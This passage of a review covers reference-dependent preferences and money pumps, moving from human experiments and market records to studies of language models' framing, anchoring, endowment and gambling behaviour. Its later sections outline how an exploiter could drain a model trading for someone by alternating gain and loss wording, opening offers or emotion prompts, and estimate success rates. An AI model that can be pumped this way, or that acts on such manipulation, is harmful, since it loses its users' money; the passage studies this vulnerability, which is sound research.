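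European rules require brokers and advisers to notify a client whose portfolio has fallen by 10% since the start of the quarter. The client can ignore the message, so it works like a non-binding loss limit. Heimer and colleagues warn regulators that it might reassure people enough to buy riskier assets and then fail to make them sell when prices fall. The researchers did not test this directly.

### Winnings and losses that nobody has settled

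In free play, people stopped early when ahead and continued when behind, but other experiments have found the reverse. In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, Thaler and Johnson (1990) gave people a range of gambling scenarios. According to a summary in *Effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking*, people were more willing to take a risk just after a gain. Thaler and Johnson called this the house money effect because people seem to treat recent winnings as the casino's money, and see losses only as reductions in their gain until the winnings run out. After a loss, people usually became more cautious, but they were more willing to gamble if a bet offered a chance to win back what they had lost (the break-even effect).

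Both effects appear to some extent in betting records. *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* finds that horse-race bettors take bigger risks after winning, mostly with the money they have won, and play safe after losing. They like to break even, but don't necessarily choose riskier bets to do it.

Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, proposed that people avoid risk after a realised loss, when money has changed hands, and take more risk after a paper loss, which is still only a number on a screen. In his main experiment, which *Closing a mental account* (Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber, 2020) describes and repeats, people bet on four rolls of a die. Each bet had a one-in-six chance of returning seven times the stake, and otherwise the stake was lost. After the third roll, half the participants settled up, and those who had lost took the money out of an envelope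 and handed it back. The others only saw their balance. Among people who had lost all three rolls, those with paper losses then raised their stakes by an average of 23 cents, while those who had paid cut theirs by an average of 15 cents.

Merkle and colleagues attribute such results to when the reference point resets. While a bet is unsettled, people judge the next result together with the earlier ones. Once it is settled, the reference point moves to their current wealth. Suppose a player with λ = 2 and no probability weighting or diminishing sensitivity considers staking €1 on the die for a gain of €6 if she wins.

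| Her position before the bet | 1-in-6 chance of gaining €6 | 5-in-6 chance of losing €1 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier results, or all of them settled | 1.00 | −1.67 | −0.67 |
| €6 ahead, not settled | 1.00 | −0.83 | 0.17 |
| €6 behind, not settled | 2.00 | −1.67 | 0.33 |

She refuses the bet when she starts afresh. She accepts it when she is ahead, because a lost euro only reduces her winnings and so doesn't count double. She also accepts it when she is behind, because a win cancels a loss and so counts double. Once she has settled up, she refuses it again.

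The evidence for this is weaker than it appeared from Imas's original results. With 203 participants, Merkle and colleagues found a difference of 16 cents after losses, which was not statistically significant, whereas Imas had found 38 cents. People cut their stakes after paying their losses but barely raised them after paper losses. But after gains, Merkle and colleagues found a significant difference of 22 cents, and Imas's data contain a similar effect that he had not analysed. Of the 12 people who were ahead by no more than €2, 11 staked no more than they had won.

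The effect also seems to require a small chance of a large gain. In experiments with 304 people, it disappeared when Merkle and colleagues changed the die game to offer even odds or a small but likely gain. *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes* (2019) likewise found little difference between realised and paper results when people mostly chose gambles with a small chance of a large loss.

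This may partly explain why the coin tossers didn't play on with the house's money, since their bets had even odds. Their persistence after losses is harder to reconcile with the die game, where people with paper losses at even odds did not raise their stakes on average. But the die players had only one roll left, while the coin tossers had up to 25 more chances to recover. Die players who could still break even raised their stakes by 11 cents, while those who no longer could lowered theirs by 38 cents. This difference fits the break-even effect, but it is based on only 22 people.

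Outside the laboratory, *Fully Closed: Individual Responses to Realized Gains and Losses* examined investors after forced sales. On average, they reinvested 83% of the money if the sale made a gain and 40% if it made a loss. This supports the idea that a realised loss makes people cautious, though the study doesn't compare them with investors whose losses remained on paper.

### What an exploiter would have to add

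None of these experiments included someone who profits each time a person changes her mind. Participants set and dropped their limits for free. A casino could test whether people would pay to set a limit when they arrive and pay again to lift it.

An exploiter can also profit from the timing of settlement. Suppose the player in the table is €6 ahead and her winnings are still unsettled. The exploiter sells her the €1 bet for a fee of 10 cents, and she accepts because the bet is still worth 0.07 to her after the fee. Before rolling the die, he pays out her winnings. This moves her reference point, so the bet is now worth −0.67 to her, and she pays 30 cents to cancel it. She again has her winnings and no bet, but is 40 cents poorer, and the exploiter has taken no risk.

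He cannot repeat this until she has another unsettled result, and she would refuse the bet if she foresaw how the payout would affect her. The reset would also have to be strong enough to make her pay to cancel. In the die experiment, settling up changed people's stakes by only about 20 cents out of a possible €2, which suggests that many players would not pay.

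## Market records: investors, home sellers, taxi drivers and shoppers

In the die experiments, the experimenters decided when a loss became final, but an investor decides for herself. If she paid $50 for a share that now trades at $40, she has only a paper loss until she sells, and she can put off selling for years. Brokers, land registries, taxi meters and supermarket checkouts record many such decisions. These records cover far more people than any experiment, but researchers have to infer from prices and dates what reference point, if any, people used.

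### Selling winners and keeping losers

The best-known evidence for the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winners sooner than losers, comes from Terrance Odean's 1998 study of 10,000 accounts at an American discount broker. Simply counting sales would be misleading, because investors own more winners in a rising market and so sell more of them. Odean therefore took each day on which an investor sold something and compared what she sold with what she could have sold:

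- proportion of gains realised = gains realised ÷ (gains realised + paper gains)
- proportion of losses realised = losses realised ÷ (losses realised + paper losses)

An investor who owns five winners and five losers, and sells two winners and one loser, has realised 40% of the gains and 20% of the losses. Odean's investors realised 14.8% of their gains and 9.8% of their losses. Over the following year, the winners they sold outperformed the losers they kept by an average of 3.4 percentage points, or $340 on a $10,000 holding.

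Prospect theory can explain this if the purchase price is the reference point. Suppose each share has an even chance of rising or falling by $10. With Tversky and Kahneman's value function and no probability weighting, selling the $40 share that cost $50 is worth −17.1 and keeping it is worth −15.7, so the investor keeps it. If the share had risen to $60, selling would be worth 7.6 and keeping it 7.0, so she would sell.

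But she might also keep the loser because she expects it to recover. The CFA Institute's (1999) summary of Odean's study mentions the possibility that investors believe today's losers will soon outperform today's winners. The later returns suggest that this belief was wrong on average, but investors may still have held it. Taxes are a less promising explanation, since American investors can usually lower their tax bill by realising losses and postponing gains. In December, just before the tax year ended, Odean's investors did realise a larger share of their losses than of their gains.

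Later evidence also points towards beliefs. Ben-David and Hirshleifer (2011), in *Are Investors Really Reluctant to Realize their Losses*, found that the chance of selling is V-shaped, higher after large gains or losses than after small ones, with little sign of a jump where a loss turns into a gain. We would expect such a jump if people simply liked to realise gains and hated to realise losses. *Irrational beliefs may drive the disposition effect* (2025), an experiment with 237 finance professionals, found the effect in 34% of them and traced it mainly to their failure to revise their beliefs enough after news about an asset.

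It is also unclear whether investors judge each share separately. *Investors less likely to sell losing stocks* (Alsup, 2023) reports research by Baolian Wang at the University of Florida, which found that investors are more reluctant to sell a losing share when their whole portfolio is at a loss. The same pattern of sales could therefore come from several reference points, or from mistaken forecasts. Researchers have also looked for the disposition effect in language models, and they have the same problem telling these causes apart.

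Whatever its cause, the effect is not a money pump, because an investor who keeps a losing share gives up a better return but doesn't pay anyone for a swap. If her reference point is the purchase price, it stays fixed while she owns the share. That prevents an exploiter from moving it back and forth, but it also makes her keep the share.

An investor's reference point may drift downwards after a loss. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Why Do Investors Sell Losers* (Lee, Kräussl and colleagues, 2010), it fell further the larger the loss was and the longer it lasted. Lee and colleagues argue that pessimistic investors are most likely to sell a losing share when they have adapted little to its earlier losses, although one might expect getting used to a loss to make selling easier. Their results support the idea that adaptation and expectations interact. So a reference point that moves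 with the price may not overcome the reluctance to sell.

### Traders and home sellers who want to break even

Professional traders also try to win back losses. Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway's 2005 study followed people who traded Treasury bond futures on their own account at the Chicago Board of Trade. Those who had lost money in the morning were about 16% more likely to take above-average risk in the afternoon than those who had made money. The traders with morning losses bought at higher prices and sold at lower prices than had just prevailed, and the prices they set didn't last as long as those set by other traders.

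These records come closest to showing an exploiter at work when a losing trader pays too much for a contract. The seller can expect to buy it back for less once the price returns to normal, and may get the same opportunity whenever the trader has another bad morning. But the trader does not go through a cycle of swaps, and he sometimes wins his money back.

Home sellers also seem to care about what they paid. David Genesove and Christopher Mayer studied condominiums in central Boston in the 1990s, after prices had fallen. Owners who faced a loss raised their asking price by 25–35% of the gap between what they had paid and the home's expected selling price. They sold for more, by 3–18% of the gap, but took longer to sell. An owner who had paid $250,000 for a home now worth $200,000 would thus ask an extra $12,500 to $17,500 and get an extra $1,500 to $9,000.

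Holding out is therefore not clearly a mistake. The owner gets more money but waits months for it, and may miss the chance to move. Genesove and Mayer also found that the effect on asking prices was half as large for owners who didn't live in their property.

A 2022 study of Danish housing records by Steffen Andersen and co-authors gives more direct evidence that the purchase price matters. An unusually large number of homes sold for almost exactly what their owners had paid. Owners facing a loss set much higher asking prices relative to their home's estimated value. The researchers estimated that losses affected households roughly 2.5 times as much as gains. Their model couldn't explain why the purchase price mattered less to households under greater financial pressure.

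### How fast a taxi driver's target moves

A target in someone's head is harder to observe than a purchase price. In 1997 Colin Camerer and co-authors reported that New York taxi drivers worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. They proposed that drivers set themselves a daily earnings target and stop when they reach it.

Such a target is costly. Suppose a driver wants $240 a day and earns $40 an hour on Monday and $24 an hour on Tuesday. He works six hours on Monday and ten on Tuesday, and makes $480. If he had worked eight hours each day, he would have made $512 for the same sixteen hours.

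The economist Henry Farber challenged both the method and the conclusion. Researchers calculate the hourly wage by dividing a day's income by its hours, so if a record overstates the hours, the driver appears to have worked long for low pay. Camerer and co-authors tried to avoid this by using other drivers' wages on the same day, but Farber objected that this did not remove the effect of anything that influenced all drivers that day. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008), Farber found that a driver's target, if he had one, varied a lot from day to day, and that most shifts ended before he reached it. In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2014), Farber used five years of electronic trip records and concluded that drivers tend to work more when they can earn more, whether or not they expected the higher earnings.

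Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, suggest why the evidence conflicted. Earlier tests mostly assumed that a driver's target stays the same all day. If the target rises after a good morning, the morning's earnings will no longer make him stop early, and a test based only on total earnings will show a weak effect.

Thakral and Tô used the electronic records of New York's licensed cabs for 2013. After data cleaning, the records covered 5.8 million shifts by more than 37,000 drivers. A typical shift had 22 trips and brought in about $270 before costs. After each trip, a driver either looks for another passenger or goes home. They compared drivers who had worked equally long, allowing for each driver's habits, the time, the weather and the neighbourhood where the last trip ended.

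After 8.5 hours, a driver had a 13.2% chance of stopping at the end of a trip. Earning about $26 (10%) more than usual over the shift raised this chance to about 13.6%. The effect depended heavily on when the driver earned the money.

| Hour in which the driver earned the extra $26 | Change in his chance of stopping at 8.5 hours |
|---|---|
| First, second or third | almost none |
| Fourth | +1.0% |
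| Fifth | +3.6% |
| Sixth | +4.9% |
| Seventh | +7.9% |
| Eighth | +10.2% |

A fixed target can't explain this pattern, because every dollar would bring the driver equally close to it. A target that adjusted at once can't explain it either, since extra earnings would raise the target by the same amount and leave him no closer. Thakral and Tô therefore estimated a model in which the target moves part of the way after each trip:

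new target = 0.84 × old target + 0.16 × what he now expects to earn that day

This resembles the averaging rule for aspiration levels, with a speed of 0.16 per trip, but the target moves towards expected earnings for the whole day instead of the latest result. It adjusts for about 40% of a surprise within an hour and about 90% within four hours. Suppose a driver expects to make $270 and a long trip brings in an extra $50. An hour later his target is $290, and he is on course to beat it by $30. After four hours his target is $315, and he is on course to beat it by $5.

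Loss aversion gives a driver who is ahead of the target less reason to keep driving. Thakral and Tô estimate that a dollar below the target counts 2.6 times as much as a dollar above it. When they held the target fixed within the day, the model fitted the data significantly worse and this estimate fell to 2.0. Adding diminishing sensitivity, or treating the target as a range of possible incomes, only slightly changed the estimated speed at which the target adjusts.

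They also tested other explanations for the table. A driver might have earned more in the last hour because he worked harder, and then stopped because he was tired. So they used only the variation in earnings that came from how fast nearby traffic was moving, and recent earnings still had a strong effect. Good earnings also didn't signal that business was about to slow down, since one good hour tended to follow another. New drivers didn't react more strongly to recent earnings than experienced ones. Drivers who owned their cabs, and so were less likely to be short of cash, reacted more strongly than the rest.

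The evidence for adaptation is strong because the effect fades steadily with time. If a driver's target were just what he had expected an hour or a trip earlier, there would be a sharp break between the latest earnings and all earlier ones, and the data don't show one. The psychological cause is less certain, and Thakral and Tô also explore an explanation based on salience, in which recent earnings attract more attention.

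Freezing the target would make things worse for these drivers, because they would keep going home early on good days. A target that adjusted instantly would have no effect on when they stopped. The actual targets adjust, but not instantly, so drivers lose most when good luck comes late in the shift.

A firm that wants drivers to stay on the road could use this delay by paying an unexpected bonus in the first hours, because their target will have risen to include it by the time they think of stopping. In the eighth hour, the same $26 would raise the chance of stopping from 13.2% to about 14.6%. A bonus at either time leaves drivers with more money, so it can influence when they stop, but it isn't a money pump. A regular bonus might not work, since drivers would come to expect it.

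Reference points probably do not adjust at the same speed for everyone. Thakral and Tô cite a study of unemployed people in Hungary, which found that their income reference points took several months to adjust. They also cite research on people who move to another city, whose spending on housing at first reflects the prices they were used to. This effect disappears for those who move again within the new city in the first year.

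Evidence from other countries also supports income targets. *Taxi Drivers’ Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* studies how drivers in Singapore respond when passengers cancel or never turn up, which the drivers can't control, and finds that they behave as income targeting predicts. Dupas and Robinson, in *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, studied 257 bicycle taxi drivers in western Kenya and found that many treat the cash they need that day as their target. They suggest the target helps a driver keep going when he is exhausted and tempted to quit. If so, he might earn less without it, even though it sometimes makes him stop too soon.

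### What an arbitrageur could take from a shopper

Taxi records show when drivers stop working, but not whether their choices are inconsistent enough for a trader to exploit. Supermarket records allow a more direct test. Suppose a shopper buys tea and coffee in two different weeks.

| | Price of tea | Price of coffee | What she buys | What she pays | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
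| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 tea, 2 coffees | $5 | $4 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 teas, 1 coffee | $5 | $4 |

In each week she could have bought the other basket for a dollar less. No fixed ranking of baskets in which more is better can explain both choices, because each choice implies that she prefers the basket she bought that week. An arbitrageur could buy each basket in the week when it costs $4 and sell it to her in the week when she pays $5. He would make $2 without keeping any tea or coffee. The money pump index expresses this profit as a share of her spending, here $2 out of $10, or 20%.

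Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, use the same numbers and add a second example to show that an arbitrageur's profit doesn't prove irrationality. A shopper buys one unit of each of two goods when both cost $1, and two units of each when both cost $2. An arbitrageur who bought the larger basket early and sold it to her later would again make $2 overall. But she may want more of both goods during a festival, even at a higher price. The index leaves out such cases by counting only cycles in which the arbitrageur doesn't lose money at any step. This is equivalent to testing the generalised axiom of revealed preference, a standard condition for consistent choice.

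Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, introduced the index and applied it to 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern city between 1991 and 1993. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods and found that 396 households violated the axiom at least once. But the average index was only about 6%, or $12.80 of an average monthly food bill of $213.

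The index covers only the months that form a cycle, so the $12.80 does not apply to every month. On average, about three of the 325 possible pairs were inconsistent. A real arbitrageur would also need to know in advance what a household was going to buy. Echenique and colleagues call their arbitrageur a fictional character, used only to put a monetary value on the inconsistency.

Even the 6% may be too high. The records contain shelf prices, but some shoppers used coupons, so the researchers didn't always know what people could have paid. When they allowed for price errors as large as the usual variation in coupon discounts, none of the violations was big enough to reject the hypothesis that households were rational. The test tends to miss real violations, but the researchers had to cut the assumed error to a fifth of that size before it rejected rationality in about 5% of cases.

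Another difficulty was that 26 periods allow about 4 × 10^25 possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues looked only at cycles of two, three or four periods. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, estimated the average over cycles of every length. The method puts the periods in random order, forms cycles by linking the end of each stretch back to its beginning, and adds the two-period cycles that this leaves out. This gives 625 cycles for each ordering. Short cycles come up too often, so the method gives them less weight. It repeats this with new orderings until the average settles. For the same households, Kader gets an average of 6.07%, compared with 6.10% from the short cycles alone, so leaving out long cycles does not explain why the original figure was small.

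Echenique and colleagues argue that a small index means preferences are stable, since a shopper who switched between two sets of tastes would often make choices that an arbitrageur could exploit. They looked for this in purchases of ice cream, which people want more in summer. The index was 1.5% for comparisons between summer and winter and 2.2% between winter and spring, so the change of season did not raise it. But they note that groceries are often cheaper when demand for them peaks. If ice cream is cheap when people want more of it, their choices can look consistent even though their tastes have changed.

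A large index also doesn't show that a reference point has moved. Suppose the shopper in Kőszegi and Rabin's model who values a mug at $10 has $20 to spend each time. On Monday she doesn't expect to buy a mug, so she refuses one at $6 and spends all her money on other things. On Friday she has been expecting to buy one, so she pays $15 for it and has $5 left for other things. Friday's basket would have cost $11 on Monday, $9 less than she spent that day, and she could still have afforded Monday's basket on Friday. Her index is $9 out of the $40 she spent in total, or 22.5%.

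A woman who broke her only mug on Thursday could leave the same record. To tell the two women apart, a researcher would have to know what each expected, which checkout data don't include. Both women also keep their mugs, whereas in a money pump the seller would have to buy the mug back for less. Supermarket data contain only purchases, so they couldn't show this.

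## Experiments on single choices by language models

Researchers can't tell from checkout records whether a shopper bought a mug because their reference point moved or because their old mug broke. Tests on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can rule out such changes in circumstances. Researchers give a model the same choice many times in separate conversations, so that it remembers nothing, and change only the wording. But models change quickly, and many of these studies tested models that were already a year or two old.

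### Saved or lost

In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One response saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. People tend to choose the sure option in this wording, but they tend to gamble when the sure option is described as 400 people dying. The outcomes are the same, but the reference point moves from everyone dying to nobody dying. With the 1992 estimates, the sure option is worth 106 and the gamble 94 in the first wording, while the sure option is worth −439 and the gamble −353 in the second.

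In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) collected 11,519 choices in problems of this kind. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024 and the other four models from 2025. Each model received every problem in both gain and loss wording. Before choosing, it could read up to a set number of cards on such things as the options' cost, timing and worst case. The gap below is the share of safe choices under gain wording minus the share under loss wording, in percentage points, calculated from unrounded shares.

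| Model | Safe choices, gain wording, no cards | Safe choices, loss wording, no cards | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |

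Two cards narrowed the gap in every model, though in two models it widened again with four. Most of the cards counted against the gamble. The models already chose the safe option nearly every time under gain wording, so any argument against the gamble would narrow the gap, whether or not it changed the reference point. The format of the prompt also changed between no cards and two, which may have affected the gap. The narrowing therefore doesn't establish that wording affects better-informed models less.

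None of the six models wrote out its reasoning before answering. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues in which the wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps first. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave business scenarios to seven models, mostly from 2025 and including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found no such advantage for reasoning models. Irrelevant details shifted their answers at least as much as those of comparable models without reasoning, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

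In Kraishan's scenarios, gain and loss wording also shifted the choices of all seven models in the opposite direction to people's. There were only five framing problems, so the direction may depend on how those five were written. An exploiter could use a shift in either direction, as long as he could find out which wording leads to which choice.

### Frames that change more than the wording

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, March 2026) reports a much broader test, with 82 models from 11 families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Each model had to imagine a vote in which every living person chooses A or B. Those who choose A survive, and those who choose B die if too few others choose it. One prompt stated that the model would survive if it chose A, and the other stated that everyone would survive if most people chose B. The models chose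 B in 4.3% of trials with the first prompt and 68.8% with the second. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's went only from 25% to 35%.

These frames contrast self-interest with cooperation, so the result is little evidence about gains and losses. The switch may not even be inconsistent. Someone who wants everybody to survive should choose B only if she expects enough others to choose it, and she might reasonably expect more people to do so if everyone has read the cooperative version.

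A similar doubt applies to *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025), which tested GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024 or 2025. In one scenario, a coach with two minutes left in a championship game can take a small sure advantage or gamble on a bigger one. The models took the riskiest option 0.8% of the time when the game was tied and 85.6% of the time when the team was 15 points behind.

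The two versions describe different games, so this result may not be an instance of prospect theory, though it looks like one. A coach who is losing has a good reason to gamble, because a narrow defeat is no better than a heavy one. The models may have applied winning as a sensible threshold, although even the best result on offer was worth only two points, too few to close the gap.

Payne's other scenarios gave mixed results. In a career choice, the models chose the safe option 87.2% of the time when facing losses and 41.6% when facing gains, the reverse of what prospect theory predicts. In a business merger scenario, framing the outcomes as gains or losses made almost no difference. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices in purely mathematical form, the effect predicted by prospect theory disappeared. So these models do not seem to have a general rule for treating losses differently,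 and someone trying to exploit them would have to test each kind of scenario separately.

### Little loss aversion and a reversed endowment effect

Loss aversion in its narrow sense is weak in models. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) tested nine models on choices between sure sums and even-odds gambles, with stakes of up to £12. The models ranged from GPT-4o mini (2024) to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash (both late 2025). Estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient λ fell between 0.88 and 1.59, compared with 2.25 in Tversky and Kahneman's study. Most models usually chose the option that paid more on average.

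When Marks and Vollberg asked models how they would feel about one outcome at a time, most rated a gain as more intense than an equal loss. Gemini 3 Flash put large wins at the top of the scale and large losses only about halfway down. When two of the models rated many outcomes together, their ratings became nearly proportional to the money. The asymmetry barely appeared in the models' choices, so a model's rating of how a loss would feel is a poor predictor of what it will pay to avoid one.

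*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) contains the finding most directly relevant to money pumps. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model from 2025, for the prices at which it would buy and sell the same object. Its selling prices were lower than its buying prices, and other reasoning models showed a similar tendency. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to set low selling prices.

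This reversal removes the protection that the endowment effect gives people. If a model would buy a mug for $6 and sell it for $5, an exploiter can repeatedly sell it the mug and buy it back, gaining a dollar each time. The exploiter doesn't need to change the wording or move a reference point. But the prices came from answers to separate questions, and Tak and colleagues did not test whether the model would make the trades.

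In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) looked for effects of loss and ownership in second-price auctions with three bidders. They used four models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. The item was worth up to $49, and the best strategy was to bid exactly its value.

| Description of the auction | Average bid relative to the item's value |
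|---|---|
| Standard rules | −$2.67 |
| Outcomes described as gains | −$2.51 |
| Money up front, outcomes described as losses | −$3.44 |
| Money up front, payment described as a deduction from it | −$3.40 |

The differences are small, and the effect of the last description was not statistically significant once Zhu and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. Low bids in such an auction also don't lose money, though the bidder misses some items it could have bought at a good price. A direct instruction to seek risk was more harmful because it led Claude 3.5 Haiku to bid an average of $8.40 above value, which can result in paying more than the item is worth.

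The prompt's wording did more harm when the models ranked schools for a matching procedure in which an honest ranking is always best. They put 4.2% of pairs in the wrong order under the standard description and about 12.6% when the prompt introduced buying and selling prices.

### Opening offers

Anchoring, in which a number pulls later estimates or prices towards it, was the only one of Kraishan's six biases that went in the same direction as in humans. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models were more susceptible to anchoring when they had low confidence in their answer, even if it was right.

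Anchors can raise the price a model agrees to pay in a negotiation. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had models bargain over 161 items from online classified advertisements. In some runs they told the seller to open above its target price. In one example, the seller of an apartment wanted $2,550 and the buyer, GPT-4o, wanted to pay $1,530. They settled at $2,150 when the seller opened at $2,550, and at $2,450 when it opened at $2,750. By the researchers' formula, the buyer should have accepted no more than $2,244, but they had not told it this limit. The buyer reported more satisfaction with the process after the $2,450 deal than after the $2,150 one.

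Takenami and colleagues scored each deal on a scale from 1 (the buyer paid its target price) to 0 (it paid the highest acceptable price), with negative scores for higher prices. The table shows how far the score fell when the seller opened high. All four buyers are models from 2024 or early 2025, and o1 and QwQ are reasoning models.

| Buyer | Fall without a warning | Fall when warned about the tactic |
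|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Reasoning alone did not protect o1, but it made the warning more useful. In Kraishan's study, extra reasoning did not reduce anchoring either. An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced it on all five anchoring problems, though five are too few for a firm conclusion.

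Some of the extra cost may not come from bias. The buyer can treat a high opening price as evidence of what the seller will accept, and a seller instructed to open high may also bargain harder later.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that when models from the GPT and Gemini series negotiated with each other over a camera, average prices were lower if the buyer made the first offer than if the seller did. An exploiter could therefore try opening high when he sells the camera to a model and low when he buys it back. But by then the model would know what it had paid, and that price might act as an anchor against him.

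The language of the conversation can change prices even more. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) measured how much money models would accept to put up with an inconvenience. Switching the prompt from English to French, Dutch or Chinese usually raised the amount, sometimes up to a hundredfold. The six models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Llama, were current in mid-2025.

### Looking for cycles

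The three-option pump requires preferences that run in a circle. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models for such circles in June 2026, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose between investment portfolios with different average returns and risks, and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning. If a model preferred A to B and B to C, Buchanan and Foster checked whether it also preferred A to C.

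Four models chose consistently every time, and seven did so at least 95.7% of the time. The exception in the researchers' table is Claude Haiku 4.5 at 85.7%, or one reversal in seven, but their text omits this figure and gives 95.7% as the lowest. The researchers estimated that model's preferences from 25 answers per pair, so some of its reversals may be due to chance, where it liked two portfolios about equally.

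Another experiment tested continuity by changing a portfolio step by step from one the model liked less than B into one it liked more. If the model's preferences are continuous, it must at some point be indifferent between the changing portfolio and B. All twelve models passed. This result helps anyone who wants to describe the models' preferences with a formula, but it also means that an exploiter can find portfolios between which a model has almost no preference.

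Near such ties, factors other than the two portfolios' contents can decide the choice. When the portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models nearly always chose by position or label. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both also shifted the odds of choosing one over the other. By Buchanan and Foster's measure, the typical shift was about fifteenfold for Gemma 4 and about 1.2-fold for the smaller Llama 3.1 model.

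Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and averaged the answers before looking for cycles, which is right for measuring preferences. But an exploiter would choose the order. He could offer to swap two portfolios that the model liked equally, always putting the one he wanted to sell in the position the model favoured. Buchanan and Foster note that this bias does no harm when the portfolios are identical. It could do harm if the portfolios differed and the fee for each swap was too small to outweigh the bias.

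Reasoning may reduce the risk, since Tak and colleagues found that models with reasoning switched on satisfied the standard consistency conditions more often.

### More recent models

The most recent models in these studies were also the hardest to sway. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered four models from 2026 a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They looked for the sure amount at which each model stopped gambling, then rewrote the prompt in 37 ways and made 31 other versions by adding irrelevant or uninformative sentences.

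Even without the most extreme fifth of these variants, the switching point of Claude Opus 5 moved by about 0.9 tokens. Changing the order of the options moved it by 0.95 tokens, and showing the sure amounts all together instead of one at a time moved it by 1.46. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, none of these changes moved the switching point by more than 0.01 tokens.

Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because they calculate the average payoff, which is the same however the question is worded. Their evidence includes fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, with later generations steadier and more neutral towards risk. But the main test involved only gains and even odds. The researchers did not fully test whether describing outcomes as gains or losses changes the models' choices, and they expect that it does.

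Claude Opus 5 also valued the gamble at 9.1 tokens when choosing for itself and 8.0 when choosing for a person. That difference is easier to defend, since people often want an agent to be more cautious with their money than it would otherwise be.

### From one changed answer to a pump

The person who writes the prompt can set the reference point for a single choice, but to run a money pump they must change it twice and collect a payment each time. Suppose a model manages a reserve fund and holds a gamble with a one-in-three chance of keeping all $600,000. The prompt writer describes the options as money preserved and charges a small fee to swap the gamble for a sure $200,000. They then describe the same options as money lost and charge another fee to swap back.

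Llama 4 Maverick would complete the round about 80% of the time, GPT-4.1 62% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 29%. These estimates assume that each model answers as it did in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment without cards, that its two choices are independent, and that the fees make no difference.

These figures are probably too high for a real sequence of trades. In the experiment, the models owned neither option, paid nothing and began each choice in a new conversation. A model with the first swap still in its context might detect that it was buying back what it had just sold. The exploiter would do better against a system that handles each request separately and keeps no record. Wang and Zhang point out that companies run models this way, for instance in customer service.

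An exploiter who controlled more of the prompt could also use emotion. Qwen3-4B almost never gambled when Tak and colleagues told it to feel fear, but it gambled more when they told it to feel anger, even when the sure sum was larger than the gamble's average payoff. An exploiter could sell the model a gamble after telling it to feel anger, then charge it to get out after telling it to feel fear.

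No published study appears to have run a complete money pump on a language model. Buchanan and Foster warn that money pumps are a danger to people who let models trade for them, but their experiments involved no trading. A direct test would give the model one of the options, alternate the wording, and raise the fee for trading until the model refused. Running the test with and without a record of earlier trades would show whether memory is enough to stop the pump.

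## Experiments on language models that gamble and trade

A model that answers one question per conversation has no past results that could shift its target or reference point. When a model gambles or trades over many rounds, the prompt can show its earlier wins and losses, and researchers can see whether its goals and stakes change in response. None of these experiments includes an exploiter who charges for swaps, but some include a casino with an edge on every bet.

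### A losing slot machine

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 each to play a slot machine. Each bet had a 30% chance of returning three times the stake, so a $10 bet returned $9 on average, and the best choice was to stop at once. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and two, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, are small enough to run on a single computer.

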